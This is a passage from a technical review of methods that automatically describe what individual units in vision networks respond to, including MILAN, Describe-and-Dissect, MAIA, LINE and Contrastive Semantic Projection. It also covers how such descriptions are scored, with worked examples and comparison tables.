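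MILAN's vocabulary also shrinks when it describes a new kind of network. After training on classifiers, it described all 8,736 BigGAN units with 202 different words, at an average of 2.1 words per unit. The human annotators used 1,147 different words for the 1,536 units in the first layer of one BigGAN. Some of this difference is expected because three people described each unit, but 202 words are too few to distinguish thousands of units.

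### What BERTScore can and cannot show

A high BERTScore means that MILAN's wording resembles what people wrote about the same pictures. This is useful evidence of how well the captioner works, but only indirect evidence of what the unit detects. The annotators saw only the exemplar set, which could mislead them about the unit, and MILAN would score higher if it repeated their mistake.

A description can also be clearly wrong even when its wording is similar to a person's. For one unit, a person wrote "horizontal lines" and MILAN wrote "diagonal lines". BERTScore probably rates this as a good match, because the phrases share a word and "horizontal" and "diagonal" occur in similar contexts. Zhang and colleagues showed that their measure agrees with human judgement better than older measures do, but they tested it on translations and captions, which are mostly full sentences. In a phrase of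 two or three words, one wrong word can change the whole meaning.

The human descriptions are also an unreliable standard. When Hernandez and colleagues compared the annotators with each other, the average BERTScore was only .17 to .27, depending on the network. MILAN's scores in the main comparison were all higher, so it appeared to agree with people more than they agreed with each other. One possible reason is that MILAN only had to match one of three people. The BERTScore program can take several reference texts and return the score for the closest one, according to the release notes on PyUp, a site that tracks software packages, though Hernandez and colleagues may not have used this option. Another possible reason is that a generic phrase can be moderately similar to all three descriptions even when they have little in common.

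Bai, Iyer and colleagues found strong evidence for the second explanation in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024). They picked 103 ResNet-152 units for which at least two of the three human descriptions were similar, and compared several sets of machine-written descriptions with the human ones. They also tried giving every unit the same description, "depictions", which on average scored higher than MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and their own method on BERTScore and two other similarity measures. On one of those measures, "depictions" scored 0.25, MILAN scored 0.14, and the human descriptions scored 0.12 when compared with each other. Bai and colleagues concluded that MILANNOTATIONS is too noisy to use as the correct answer when comparing methods.

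Their BERTScores are all around .85, evidently because they weren't rescaled, so they can't be compared with the scores in the tables above. The result makes small differences in those tables hard to trust, but it doesn't make them all meaningless. MILAN's correction discourages common phrases, yet it raised agreement with the annotators on all four networks, which would be surprising if BERTScore rewarded only vagueness.

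Hernandez and colleagues themselves describe these comparisons as mainly "a sanity check" of the captioner and the language model. They argue that the real test of such a tool is whether people can use it, and they use MILAN's descriptions to ablate, audit and repair classifiers.

### Three kinds of failure

The MILAN paper gives an example of each of three ways in which descriptions go wrong.

| Unit in | Human description | MILAN's description |
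|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects | noodle dishes |
| BigGAN | sea life | similar color patterns |
| DINO | the crowd | athletes |

In the AlexNet example, MILAN mislabeled brass instruments as food. This kind of error is the most misleading of the three, because the description is specific and sounds plausible. The unit will turn up when someone searches the descriptions for food, but not when they search for musical instruments.

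The description in the BigGAN example, "similar color patterns", is vague. It may well be true of the pictures, but it would be equally true of many other units, and a search for fish or coral would not find this one. Hernandez and colleagues attribute this kind of failure to concepts missing from the training data.

In the DINO example, MILAN described the surroundings instead of the marked regions. The unit responds to spectators at sports events, and the athletes are elsewhere in the picture. This may be partly because of how the captioner uses the mask. Multiplying by the mask removes positions outside the marked region, but in the deeper layers of ResNet-101, each remaining position already contains information about a large part of the picture.

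MILAN also leaves things out. Its description of a unit for dog faces and cupcakes doesn't mention the cupcakes. Sometimes the text repeats itself, as in "sewer cover, text on a sign, text on a sign, text on", which stops mid-phrase because the captioner reached its limit of 15 words.

### How MILAN did in later tests

Later tests of MILAN have mostly come from the developers of competing methods. Oikarinen and Weng tested it alongside their own method, CLIP-Dissect, on the output units of ResNet-50. The average similarity between the descriptions and the class names was 0.28 for MILAN, 0.30 for Network Dissection, and 0.53 for CLIP-Dissect with its list of 20,000 words. This test is hard for MILAN because it was trained only on hidden units and its short everyday phrases rarely match names as specific as "sea lion". For hidden units, Oikarinen and Weng judged MILAN's descriptions to be sometimes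 very accurate, but often too generic and sometimes wrong.

Bai and colleagues had paid raters judge descriptions of 800 hidden units from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and 200 from a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. Both networks are close relatives of networks in MILANNOTATIONS, so MILAN should have described their units well. For each unit, raters saw ten highly activating images and scored descriptions from four methods on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant that they neither agreed nor disagreed. MILAN averaged 3.21 on ResNet-50 and 3.14 on ResNet-18, while CLIP-Dissect averaged 3.67 and 3.52. Raters chose MILAN's description as the best of the four about 13% of the time, roughly half the rate expected from random choice.

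Bai and colleagues showed the images with the highest average activation, and they acknowledge that images with the highest peak activation would probably have suited MILAN better. This choice could explain some of the gap, but a rating just above neutral is still low for networks so similar to the ones MILAN was trained on.

Another of their experiments tests how well descriptions help find units by name, without using raters or reference descriptions. They took class names from other picture collections, such as CIFAR-10, and for each name found the unit in the last group of layers of ResNet-50 with the closest description. They then measured how well that unit's activation separated pictures of the class from other pictures. Units chosen using MILAN's descriptions had an average AUC of 0.59 on CIFAR-10 and 0.65 on both CIFAR-100 and Places365 (guessing gives 0.5). Units chosen using descriptions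 from Bai and colleagues' own method scored between 0.70 and 0.74. Both methods described the same units, so the layer contained better detectors than the ones found with MILAN's descriptions. Bai and colleagues suspect that MILAN's phrases were too generic to single out the better detectors.

*CoSy* (2024), a later paper on testing descriptions, lists MILAN's main drawbacks as needing a specially collected dataset and having to train a model. The descriptions cost a modest $4,900 or so, at $0.08 each for some 60,000. But extending MILAN to medical scans, for example, would probably require people who can interpret scans to annotate units from networks trained on them. Oikarinen and Weng add that a method built on a general-purpose model such as CLIP improves whenever someone releases a better model, while MILAN needs new annotations to improve.

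## What do ready-made language and image models add to labelling?

MILAN's captioner learned its wording from some 60,000 descriptions that people were paid to write. Later methods skip this training and combine existing models trained on very large collections of pictures and text. Captioners and language models give these methods a much wider vocabulary than MILAN's. Some methods also use image generators to make new pictures from a proposed description, then measure whether those pictures activate the unit.

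### Captioning, summarising and choosing

Bai and colleagues call their method Describe-and-Dissect. For each unit, it

1. finds the most activating pictures in a probing dataset, crops out the regions where the unit is most active, and adds the crops to the dataset, so that a small detail can fill a whole picture;
2. has BLIP, a captioning model, write a caption for each of the top pictures and crops, and has the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo turn the captions into five candidate descriptions of what most of them have in common;
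3. has Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator, make ten pictures of each candidate, runs all 50 through the network, and ranks them by the unit's activation.

The score of a candidate is

score = (5 − r) · E

Here r is the candidate's place among the five candidates. The program averages the squared ranks of each candidate's five best pictures, and the candidate with the lowest average gets r = 1. E is the average similarity, in CLIP's embedding, between the candidate's generated pictures and the original pictures that activated the unit.

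Suppose the best pictures of "dogs" rank 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7, and those of "dogs on grass" rank 3, 6, 8, 9 and 10. The averages of the squared ranks are 19 and 58, so "dogs" comes first and gets a factor of 4, while "dogs on grass" comes second and gets 3. "Dogs on grass" can still win if its E is more than a third higher. This makes the test somewhat weaker than it looks, because if most of the original pictures happen to show grass, E will be higher for the candidate that mentions grass, whether or not the unit responds to it.

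In the crowdsourced study where MILAN scored just above neutral, Describe-and-Dissect averaged 4.15 out of 5 on ResNet-50 and 4.14 on ResNet-18. CLIP-Dissect came second. Raters picked Describe-and-Dissect's description as the best of four for 51% of the ResNet-50 units and 55% of the ResNet-18 units. But Describe-and-Dissect's pipeline selected the pictures that raters saw, which may have favoured its descriptions.

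Most of the labels' quality seems to come from the captions and the summary. When Bai and colleagues skipped the third step and used the first candidate, the average rating on 200 units fell only from 3.97 to 3.84, and it did not change in the earliest group of layers.

Free wording is also less of an advantage when a single common word is enough. On the output units of ResNet-50, Describe-and-Dissect's descriptions had a similarity of 0.46 to the class names, while MILAN's scored 0.28 and CLIP-Dissect's 0.53. Bai and colleagues left CLIP-Dissect out of this comparison because a word list can contain the right answer. They found single words more limiting in the hidden layers.

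### An agent that designs its own tests

Describe-and-Dissect uses generated pictures once, to choose among candidates that it has already written. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, let the results of one test determine the next. Their system, MAIA, is built around GPT-4V, a language model that also accepts pictures. GPT-4V writes short Python programs, receives the results, and writes further programs until it settles on a description. The programs can

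- retrieve the 15 ImageNet pictures that activate the unit most;
- generate pictures from text with Stable Diffusion;
- edit a picture according to a written instruction;
- ask a fresh copy of GPT-4V, which has no record of the earlier tests, to describe the pictures or summarise what they share.

The fresh copy guards against confirmation bias, since a model that has already proposed "dogs" may report dogs too readily in the next set of pictures.

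MAIA often begins an investigation with the exemplar set. In one case, it then generated images of a bow tie on a pet and on a child to see whether the wearer made a difference. In another, it edited antelope horns onto a horse, a combination unlikely to appear in a photograph collection.

For the unit described as "grass near animals", such tests could distinguish between explanations that fit its exemplar set equally well. An agent could generate an empty lawn, a cow on a lawn and a cow on a beach. If only the cow on the lawn activated the unit strongly, neither "grass" nor "animals" would be enough on its own. The agent could then edit the cow out of that picture to check that the activation falls, or replace it with a dog or a tractor to test how broad the "animals" part of the description should be.

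Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on 100 units from each of three networks: ResNet-152, DINO and the image half of a CLIP model. They compared its descriptions with MILAN's and, for a quarter of the units, with those of human experts who could run the same kinds of programs. For each description, GPT-4 wrote prompts for seven pictures that should activate the unit and seven that should make no difference. Another copy of GPT-4 then picked the seven prompts from the whole pool that best fitted each description and the seven that fitted it worst. If a description is good, pictures made from its best-fitting prompts should activate the unit strongly, and those from its worst-fitting prompts weakly. MAIA did better than MILAN on all three networks and often about as well as the experts. The test only compares sources of descriptions, and can't reveal a concept that all of them missed, because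 none of the prompts would show it.

Nobody knows the correct description of a trained unit, so the researchers also built synthetic ones. Each synthetic unit is an object detector guided by a phrase, such as one taken from MILANNOTATIONS. It combines two existing models, Grounded DINO and SAM, to find and outline whatever the phrase names, and its activation is the probability that the concept is in the picture. The units come in three types of increasing difficulty. MAIA again predicted activations better than MILAN and about as well as the experts. Synthetic units are an easier test in one respect, because each is defined by a phrase, while a trained unit may respond to a mixture that no phrase describes.

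MAIA still needs supervision. Rott Shaham and colleagues report that it sometimes shows confirmation bias despite the safeguard, or draws conclusions from too few pictures.

It is also expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) replaced GPT-4V with the cheaper GPT-4o, but describing 100 units still cost about $65 for ResNet-50 and $116 for a vision transformer. Those sums include second attempts for the roughly 10 and 20 units, respectively, that got no description the first time. The three human descriptions of each unit in MILANNOTATIONS cost $0.24, although those workers ran no experiments. The same study also tried three open models, but they failed to write working code and lost track of the pictures in long prompts.

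Open models have since become more usable for running the MAIA agent. Zaigrajew and colleagues mention OpenMAIA (Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025), a version built on open-source models. *AnyBottle* (2026) also runs a MAIA agent on locally hosted models. It shortens the instructions, recommends one to three pictures or edits per program, and tells the agent to conclude after 25 rounds.

### Ten rounds of guessing

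LINE, the method of Zaigrajew and colleagues, keeps the repeated testing but gives its language model much less freedom than the agent has. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, is small enough to run on a single graphics card. It receives no images, only a list of concepts with their scores, and its only task is to propose another concept.

To fill the scoreboard, LINE runs 50 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes through the network. It keeps the five class names with the highest scores and adds five random ones for variety. It then scores all ten again on generated pictures, so that they are comparable with later proposals. Each round has four steps:

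1. The language model proposes a concept of one to three words, with instructions not to repeat earlier proposals.
2. Stable Diffusion XL generates five realistic photographs of the concept, with varied camera angles and lighting.
3. The network processes the five pictures, and LINE records the unit's activations.
4. The mean of the five activations becomes the concept's score, and the concept joins the scoreboard.

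After ten rounds, the language model receives the three best concepts and proposes a phrase for what they share. LINE scores this phrase in the same way, and the highest-scoring concept on the board becomes the label.

Zaigrajew and colleagues publish the full record for the unit whose label changed from "pool table" to "weightlifting". It is unit 1255 in the last layers of a ResNet-50 trained on scenes. The table first lists the three best of the unit's ten starting concepts.

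| Round | Concept | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|
| Start | pool table | 0.88 |
| Start | dumbbell | 0.72 |
| Start | barbell | 0.62 |
| 1 | parallel bars | 0.35 |
| 2 | flat surface | 0.11 |
| 3 | weightlifting | 1.46 |
| 4 | bar | 0.10 |
| 5 | weighted axis | 0.16 |
| 6 | iron | 0.23 |
| 7 | heavy bar | 0.18 |
| 8 | dumbbell | 0.72 |
| 9 | barbell | 0.62 |
| 10 | weight bar | 0.64 |
| Summary | table-based exercise | 0.66 |

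The language model first tried to explain "pool table" with "flat surface", which barely activated the unit. It then combined the table with the gym equipment and proposed "weightlifting", which scored far higher than anything on the starting board. No concept after the third round scored nearly as high. Three of the ten rounds repeated concepts that were already on the board, despite the instructions. The search also stayed with weights once they had scored well, so the record doesn't show why pool tables activate the unit more than dumbbells do. A low score can also result from a poor image. The generator could not make a convincing picture of "weighted axis", so that round tested very little.

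Across the networks in the study, most winning labels were still ImageNet class names from the starting board. When Zaigrajew and colleagues doubled the number of rounds, scores improved quickly for the first five or six rounds, steadily until about the fifteenth, and hardly at all afterward. In this longer version, the summary step supplied about 4% of the final labels.

LINE's scoring rule probably explains why the summary so rarely scores highest. A broad phrase such as "exercise" produces varied pictures, and those that miss what the unit responds to lower the mean. A narrow phrase scores higher if all five of its pictures show the subject that activates the unit most, even if the unit also responds to many related things. One check in the paper is consistent with this explanation. Zaigrajew and colleagues measured how well LINE's final labels and the best label on each starting board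 predicted the unit's activations over a whole collection of photographs. On average the final labels were only about 4% better, and on three of six networks they were worse.

### Storing a unit as a vector

SemanticLens, the method of Dreyer and colleagues, needs no language model and no generator. As Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, describe it, SemanticLens takes the K pictures that activate a unit most, turns each into a vector with a model like CLIP, and averages them:

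u = (1/K) Σ I(x)

I(x) is the vector of picture x, as in CLIP-Dissect, T(t) is the vector of phrase t, and u is the vector that represents the unit. The inner product u · T(t) measures how well the phrase fits the unit. A researcher can use this score to label a unit with the phrase that fits it best, or to search for the unit that best fits a given phrase.

Searching the vectors directly does not depend on how a label is worded. For the sea-life unit that MILAN called "similar color patterns", the average vector of the top pictures would probably still lie close to the vector for "fish". A new query also takes little computation, because the program computes the vectors once and each search needs only inner products.

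However, the average includes everything the pictures have in common. If a unit responds to cartons and its top pictures show cats sitting in cartons, u lies between "cat" and "carton", and "cat" may well rank first. Every picture also has the same weight in the average, so weakly activating ones can pull u away from the unit's main subject. When Bouanani and colleagues raised K from 30 to 100 on ResNet-50, pictures generated from SemanticLens's labels activated the units 14% less strongly.

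### What near-miss pictures add

A method needs pictures of cats without cartons to tell whether a unit responds to the carton or the cat. Bouanani and colleagues find such pictures in the probing dataset. For each of a unit's top pictures, they search the pictures that activate the unit less than average and take the picture with the most similar CLIP vector. FALCON had already used pictures of this kind to filter its labels, but the newer method uses them both to write candidate labels and to choose between them.

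To get candidate labels, the researchers give a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts pictures) one grid of nine top pictures and another of their nine near misses. They ask it for three concepts that appear in every top picture and in none of the near misses. For 200 SAE features, the model produced an average of 529 different labels out of 600, compared with 390 when given only the top pictures. One feature's top pictures showed women in various settings, and its near misses mostly showed men. With both grids, the labels focused on women rather than on what the people were doing.

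To choose a label, the method extends SemanticLens with a subtraction, which Bouanani and colleagues call Contrastive Semantic Projection. For a top picture x⁺ and its near miss x⁻, both with vectors of length 1, it computes

v = I(x⁺) − γ (I(x⁺) · I(x⁻)) I(x⁻)

The term in brackets measures how similar the two pictures are, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of their shared content to remove. At γ = 1, v has no component left in the near miss's direction. The method sums these vectors over all pairs, giving more weight to pictures that activate the unit more strongly, and compares the sum with each phrase as before.

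A simplified two-dimensional case shows the effect. Let "cat" have the vector (1, 0) and "carton" (0, 1). Let the top picture, a cat in a carton, be (0.8, 0.6), and the near miss, a cat on a sofa, be (1, 0). The similarity between the two pictures is 0.8, so v = (0.8 − 0.8γ, 0.6).

| γ | Score for "cat" | Score for "carton" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 |

Without the subtraction the label is "cat", and with either amount of subtraction it is "carton". The subtraction also changed the label of an SAE feature whose top pictures nearly all contained spiders. SemanticLens labelled it as a spider, but the near misses contained spiders and insects without cobwebs, and the subtraction gave "spider web". Generated pictures of spider webs activated the feature strongly, while pictures of spiders didn't.

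For 200 units of ResNet-50, Bouanani and colleagues generated pictures from each label and measured the unit's average activation on them as a percentage of its highest activation in the probing dataset. With ImageNet's larger list of about 21,000 classes as candidates, SemanticLens reached 28%, CLIP-Dissect 31% and Contrastive Semantic Projection 34%. Adding phrases written from top pictures raised Contrastive Semantic Projection to 39%, and adding phrases written from both grids instead raised it to 41%. So the subtraction and the better candidates both helped. The gains almost disappear on real photographs across the whole range of activations, where the average correlation between labels and activations was 23.3% for SemanticLens and 24.2% with the subtraction. Near misses therefore seem to improve a label's fit to what activates the unit most, but do little for the rest of its behaviour.

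Subtraction can also remove part of the right answer. For a feature that responds to elephants, the near misses were other animals from the same habitat. Subtracting them removed most of the animal-related content from the vectors, and the label changed from "elephant" to "elephant tree", a plant. With γ = 0.5, the label became "African elephant".

The problem is more serious when all the pictures look alike. In a collection of close-up photographs of skin, the average similarity between top pictures and near misses was 0.96. For a single pair with that similarity, full subtraction leaves a vector only 0.28 long, so accidental differences between the two photographs can determine the label. With the eight diagnoses as candidates, full subtraction gave a correlation of 12%, compared with 18% for SemanticLens. At γ = 0.5, with candidate phrases written by GPT-5.2 from both sets of pictures,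 the correlation rose to 25%, the best result in the study. Near misses could still be useful. For one feature, other methods gave the label "trichoscopic close-up", a type of photograph that the near misses shared, while Contrastive Semantic Projection gave "longitudinal nail streaks", a visible sign on the body.

A language model can also learn about weak responses from text alone. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) captions small image patches and gives a language model each caption and the unit's activation on that patch, scaled from 0 to 10. The model can then look for what distinguishes high scores from low ones, if the captions mention it.

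### Access, cost and breadth

None of these methods needs the network's weights, but some must run new pictures through it. SemanticLens and Contrastive Semantic Projection can work from a collection of pictures and a record of the activations, so an outside auditor could use them without running the network. Describe-and-Dissect, MAIA and LINE generate pictures and need to run them through the network.

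| Method | New pictures per unit | Likely bias of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Describe-and-Dissect | 50 | broad |
| MAIA | varies | not measured |
| LINE | up to 105 | narrow |
| SemanticLens | none | towards whatever accompanies the concept |
| Contrastive Semantic Projection | none | narrow, sometimes at the expense of the main subject |

LINE can generate up to 105 pictures per unit: five for each of ten starting concepts, ten proposals and one summary. Generating them takes 88% of its computing time. The last group of layers in ResNet-50 has 2,048 units, so labelling all of them could take about 215,000 pictures, although LINE can reuse pictures of the same concept. Labelling the same units with MAIA would cost about $1,300 at the prices in *Beyond Top Activations*. It therefore makes more sense to label a whole network with a method that generates no pictures, and to keep tests that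 generate pictures for units that someone intends to rely on.

Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute the broad labels of Describe-and-Dissect to its crops. When a crop is an unrecognisable fragment, the captioner can only describe it vaguely, and the summary becomes a phrase such as "various perched creatures". A narrow label makes a more precise prediction, but it can hide the unit's other uses from anyone searching for them. Broad labels are therefore safer for a catalogue, where missing a unit is worse than inspecting one too many.

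Ready-made models also work best on everyday photographs. Bouanani and colleagues had no suitable generator for skin images, and the open vision-language models they had used elsewhere produced generic, non-medical labels for these images. When Bai and colleagues described the units of a satellite-image classifier, "fishing" was the most common label in one layer, assigned to 42% of its units. The probing dataset also included ordinary photographs from ImageNet and Broden, so the label may correctly describe the pictures that activate those units most, but it is unlikely to explain how the units help the classifier tell a forest from a pasture.

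## How is a description scored against a unit's real responses?

Network Dissection scores its labels by IoU, INVERT uses AUC, and Describe-and-Dissect uses ratings out of 5. The same label can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* describes most of them in a common framework, called NeuronEval, and tests which scores fall when a description becomes too narrow or too broad.

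### Two lists of numbers and a score

NeuronEval needs two lists, each with one number per picture in the probing dataset:

- the activation vector a, where a(i) is the unit's activation on picture i
- the concept vector c, where c(i) is the probability that picture i shows what the description names

The score is a function s(a, c) that is higher when the lists match better. The values of c can come from existing annotations, paid raters, a model such as SigLIP, or an image generator, in which case pictures generated from the description count as showing the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues fit 19 earlier studies into this scheme. They advise scoring a description on pictures that the labelling method has not used. Comparisons with human-written phrases, such as MILAN's, fall outside the framework. The researchers consider these comparisons unreliable because they depend on each unit having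 one correct description that someone can find.

Some scores need yes-or-no values. A unit then counts as active on, for example, the 5% of pictures that activate it most, and a picture counts as showing the concept if c(i) is at least 0.5.

- Recall is the share of the active pictures that show the concept.
- Precision is the share of the pictures showing the concept on which the unit is active.
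- IoU here counts whole pictures instead of pixels.
- F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). It always ranks descriptions in the same order as IoU, because F1 = 2·IoU/(1 + IoU).

Precision and recall are defined here with the description as a prediction of when the unit is active. Some papers instead treat the unit as a detector of the concept, which swaps the two measures.

Suppose a unit responds only to pets, and the probing dataset has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active on the dogs and the cat.

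| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only IoU scores "pet" above all the other words. Recall is perfect for both "pet" and "animal", even though three of the six animals don't activate the unit. Precision is perfect for "pet", "dog" and "cat", even though "dog" and "cat" each cover only some of the pictures that activate it.

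Dividing activations into high and low discards information. Other scores use the numbers themselves. The most important is the Pearson correlation,

ρ = (1/n) Σ (a(i) − μₐ)(c(i) − μ_c) / (σₐ σ_c)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each list and n is the number of pictures. It is 1 if the activation rises in exact proportion to the concept's presence, and 0 if there is no linear relation. Cosine similarity is the same calculation without subtracting the means. Mean activation difference (MAD) is the unit's average activation on pictures with the concept minus its average on the rest.

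AUC comes in two versions. INVERT uses the one that Oikarinen and colleagues call inverse AUC, which pairs pictures that have the concept with pictures that don't. Their plain AUC pairs active pictures with inactive ones and counts how often the active picture has the higher c. AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) is the average precision as the cut-off on c is lowered step by step, with each step weighted by how much it adds to recall. Inverse AUPRC swaps the roles of a and c.

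### Deleting half the labels, or doubling them

Oikarinen and colleagues propose two sanity tests that start from a correct concept vector. The Missing Labels Test deletes each positive label with probability one half, to imitate a description that is too narrow. The Extra Labels Test adds positive labels to random pictures until their number roughly doubles, to imitate a description that is too broad. A sound scoring method should give a lower score in both tests.

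Suppose 10 of 10,000 pictures show a concept, and a unit has an activation of 1 on those 10 and 0 on the rest. The correct description scores a perfect 1 on every measure in this table.

| Score | Half the labels deleted | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.5 |
| IoU | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| AUPRC | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
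| Inverse AUC | 0.9998 | 0.75 |
| MAD | 0.9995 | 0.5 |

Inverse AUC barely changes when half the labels disappear, because almost all of its pairs are easy. The 5 pictures that still have labels form 49,975 pairs with the other 9,995 pictures, and only 25 of those pairs include a picture that lost its label. The two activations in each of these 25 pairs are equal, so each pair counts as half a win and the score drops by 12.5/49,975, or 0.00025. The average drop would be the same if the unit ranked the ten pictures that activate it above all the others, in random order. IoU falls by half because it excludes the 9,990 pictures that neither activate the unit nor have a label.

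The researchers ran both tests on units from vision and language models in eight settings. The next table gives the share of units for which each score fell by more than 0.001, with every score rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A score passed if it fell by that much for more than 90% of units in both tests, and also for more than 90% of simulated units that match their concept perfectly.

| Score | Missing Labels | Extra Labels | Result |
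|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | passes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | passes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | passes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | passes |
| Inverse AUPRC | 99.2% | 95.6% | borderline |
| WPMI | 95.9% | 58.8% | borderline |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | fails |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | fails |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | fails |
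| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | fails |
| Spearman, top-and-random | 80.0% | 59.8% | fails |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | 64.2% | 99.5% | fails |
| Spearman correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | fails |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% | fails |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | fails |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | fails |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fails |

Accuracy is the share of pictures on which the unit is active and the concept is present, or the unit is inactive and the concept is absent. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on pictures that activate the unit and the accuracy on pictures that don't, and its inverse version averages the accuracy on pictures with and without the concept. Spearman correlation compares ranks instead of values. WPMI is a mutual-information score similar to CLIP-Dissect's, and its result depends on its settings. Inverse AUPRC fails only for simulated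 units that are active on about half of all pictures.

Most of the failures occur when the concept is rare. For a simulated unit that matches its concept perfectly, deleting half the labels lowers inverse AUC by 0.026 if the concept is in 10% of the pictures, but by only 0.0003 if it is in 0.1%. IoU falls by 0.5 in both cases. Concepts are often rare in practice, because each ImageNet class covers 0.1% of the pictures and training encourages SAE features to activate rarely.

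The top-and-random versions are computed on a mix of highly activating pictures and random ones, a common shortcut in work on language models. In the example with 10,000 pictures, a random sample of 25 would include any of the ten wrongly labelled pictures only about 2.5% of the time, so a description that is too broad usually gets the same score as the correct one.

Randomly deleting labels only crudely imitates a description that is too narrow, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests with real categories, such as replacing a class with the next broader one. They call the results essentially identical. The same five scores passed, but some failing scores did noticeably better on real categories. AUC, for example, rose from 17% to 52% in the Extra Labels Test.

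Passing both tests doesn't guarantee that a score is good. Cosine similarity passes, but it depends on a unit's average activation, which has no functional importance because the next layer can cancel it out. In a test of how well each score separated correct descriptions from incorrect ones, adding 1 to every activation in one network lowered cosine similarity's result from 0.90 to 0.04 and didn't affect the other scores. In a broader comparison of this kind, mostly on output units, correlation had the highest average (0.88), followed by cosine similarity (0.87), AUPRC (0.84), and IoU and F1 (both 0.81). Precision reached 0.80 despite failing a sanity test, but recall reached only 0.67. Hidden units may behave differently, so the sanity tests are stronger evidence than this ranking.

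### What raters of top pictures can judge

Most crowd studies show people a unit's most activating pictures and ask whether a description fits. The answer depends only on the values of c for active pictures, so the study measures recall. Raters of the pet unit would see two dogs and a cat, which fit both "pet" and "animal". They wouldn't see the bear pictures, which leave the unit inactive. People may still rate an obviously vague phrase lower, so ratings on a five-point scale measure recall only approximately.

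The crowd studies in Network Dissection, CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect all used this design. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) has people write the descriptions themselves, then uses CLIP to compare their text with the pictures that activate a feature most strongly. This measures how easily people can name what those pictures have in common, but it misses the same thing as the crowd studies do.

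Measuring correlation instead requires a judgement on every picture. At $0.004 per judgement, having three raters judge each of the 50,000 pictures in the ImageNet validation set would cost $600 for one description of one unit. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (also known as *Beyond Top Activations*), Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) reduce this to $0.72 by choosing the pictures more carefully and correcting for raters' mistakes.

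Choosing pictures at random works badly. If 50 of the 50,000 show the concept, a random sample of 90 has a 91% chance of containing none of them, and then there is nothing to correlate. The researchers use importance sampling instead. SigLIP first gives a rough estimate of c for every picture. The program then picks pictures with probability proportional to

|a′(i) · c′(i) + 0.001|

where a′ and c′ are the activation and SigLIP's estimate after subtracting their means and dividing by their standard deviations. Pictures that activate the unit and probably show the concept come up most often. To avoid bias, each picture's contribution is divided by how much more often the program picks it than random sampling would. A picture that is 50 times as likely to come up therefore counts a fiftieth as much. Importance sampling reached the same accuracy as random sampling with about a thirtieth of the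 pictures.

Raters also make mistakes. On five units with clear concepts such as "lizard", they were wrong about 13% of the time. For a concept in 50 of 50,000 pictures, a single rater with that error rate would correctly mark about 44 pictures and wrongly mark about 6,500. The study combines ratings with Bayes' rule:

P(present | ratings) = πL₁ / (πL₁ + (1 − π)L₀)

Here π is the probability that the concept is present before anyone rates the picture, and L₁ and L₀ are the probabilities of getting these ratings if it is present or absent. If two raters both say yes, L₁ is 0.87² and L₀ is 0.13². With π at 0.01, the probability that the concept is present given these ratings is only 0.31, because two mistakes are a likely explanation when the concept is rare. If the study instead uses a SigLIP estimate of 0.5 for the picture as π, the probability is 0.98. Using SigLIP's estimates reduced the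 number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five.

### How labelling methods rank

Oikarinen and colleagues used this procedure to compare five methods on 100 random units from a late layer of each of two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. For each description, two raters judged each of 90 pictures. Rating the 1,000 descriptions cost $720, compared with an estimated $108,000 without the two improvements.

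One of the methods, Linear Explanations, comes from Oikarinen and Weng's 2024 paper of that name. It normally describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, chosen to fit the whole range of activations. Here the researchers limited it to one concept and used SigLIP to estimate where each concept is present. The table gives average correlations, first with π fixed at 0.01 and then with π from SigLIP.

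| Method | ResNet-50, fixed π | ResNet-50, SigLIP π | Transformer, fixed π | Transformer, SigLIP π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.211 | 0.151 | 0.238 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.186 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.166 | 0.067 | 0.090 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.164 | 0.077 | 0.121 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.094 | 0.152 |

Linear Explanations ranks first in every column, but the study's use of SigLIP may have favored it. The method uses SigLIP to choose its labels, and the study uses SigLIP to choose the pictures and, in two columns, to interpret the ratings. With fixed π, the method's lead over the next one is 0.02 to 0.03, and the standard errors of the averages are 0.011 to 0.018, so the lead could be partly due to chance. Oikarinen and Weng also developed CLIP-Dissect and contributed to Describe-and-Dissect.

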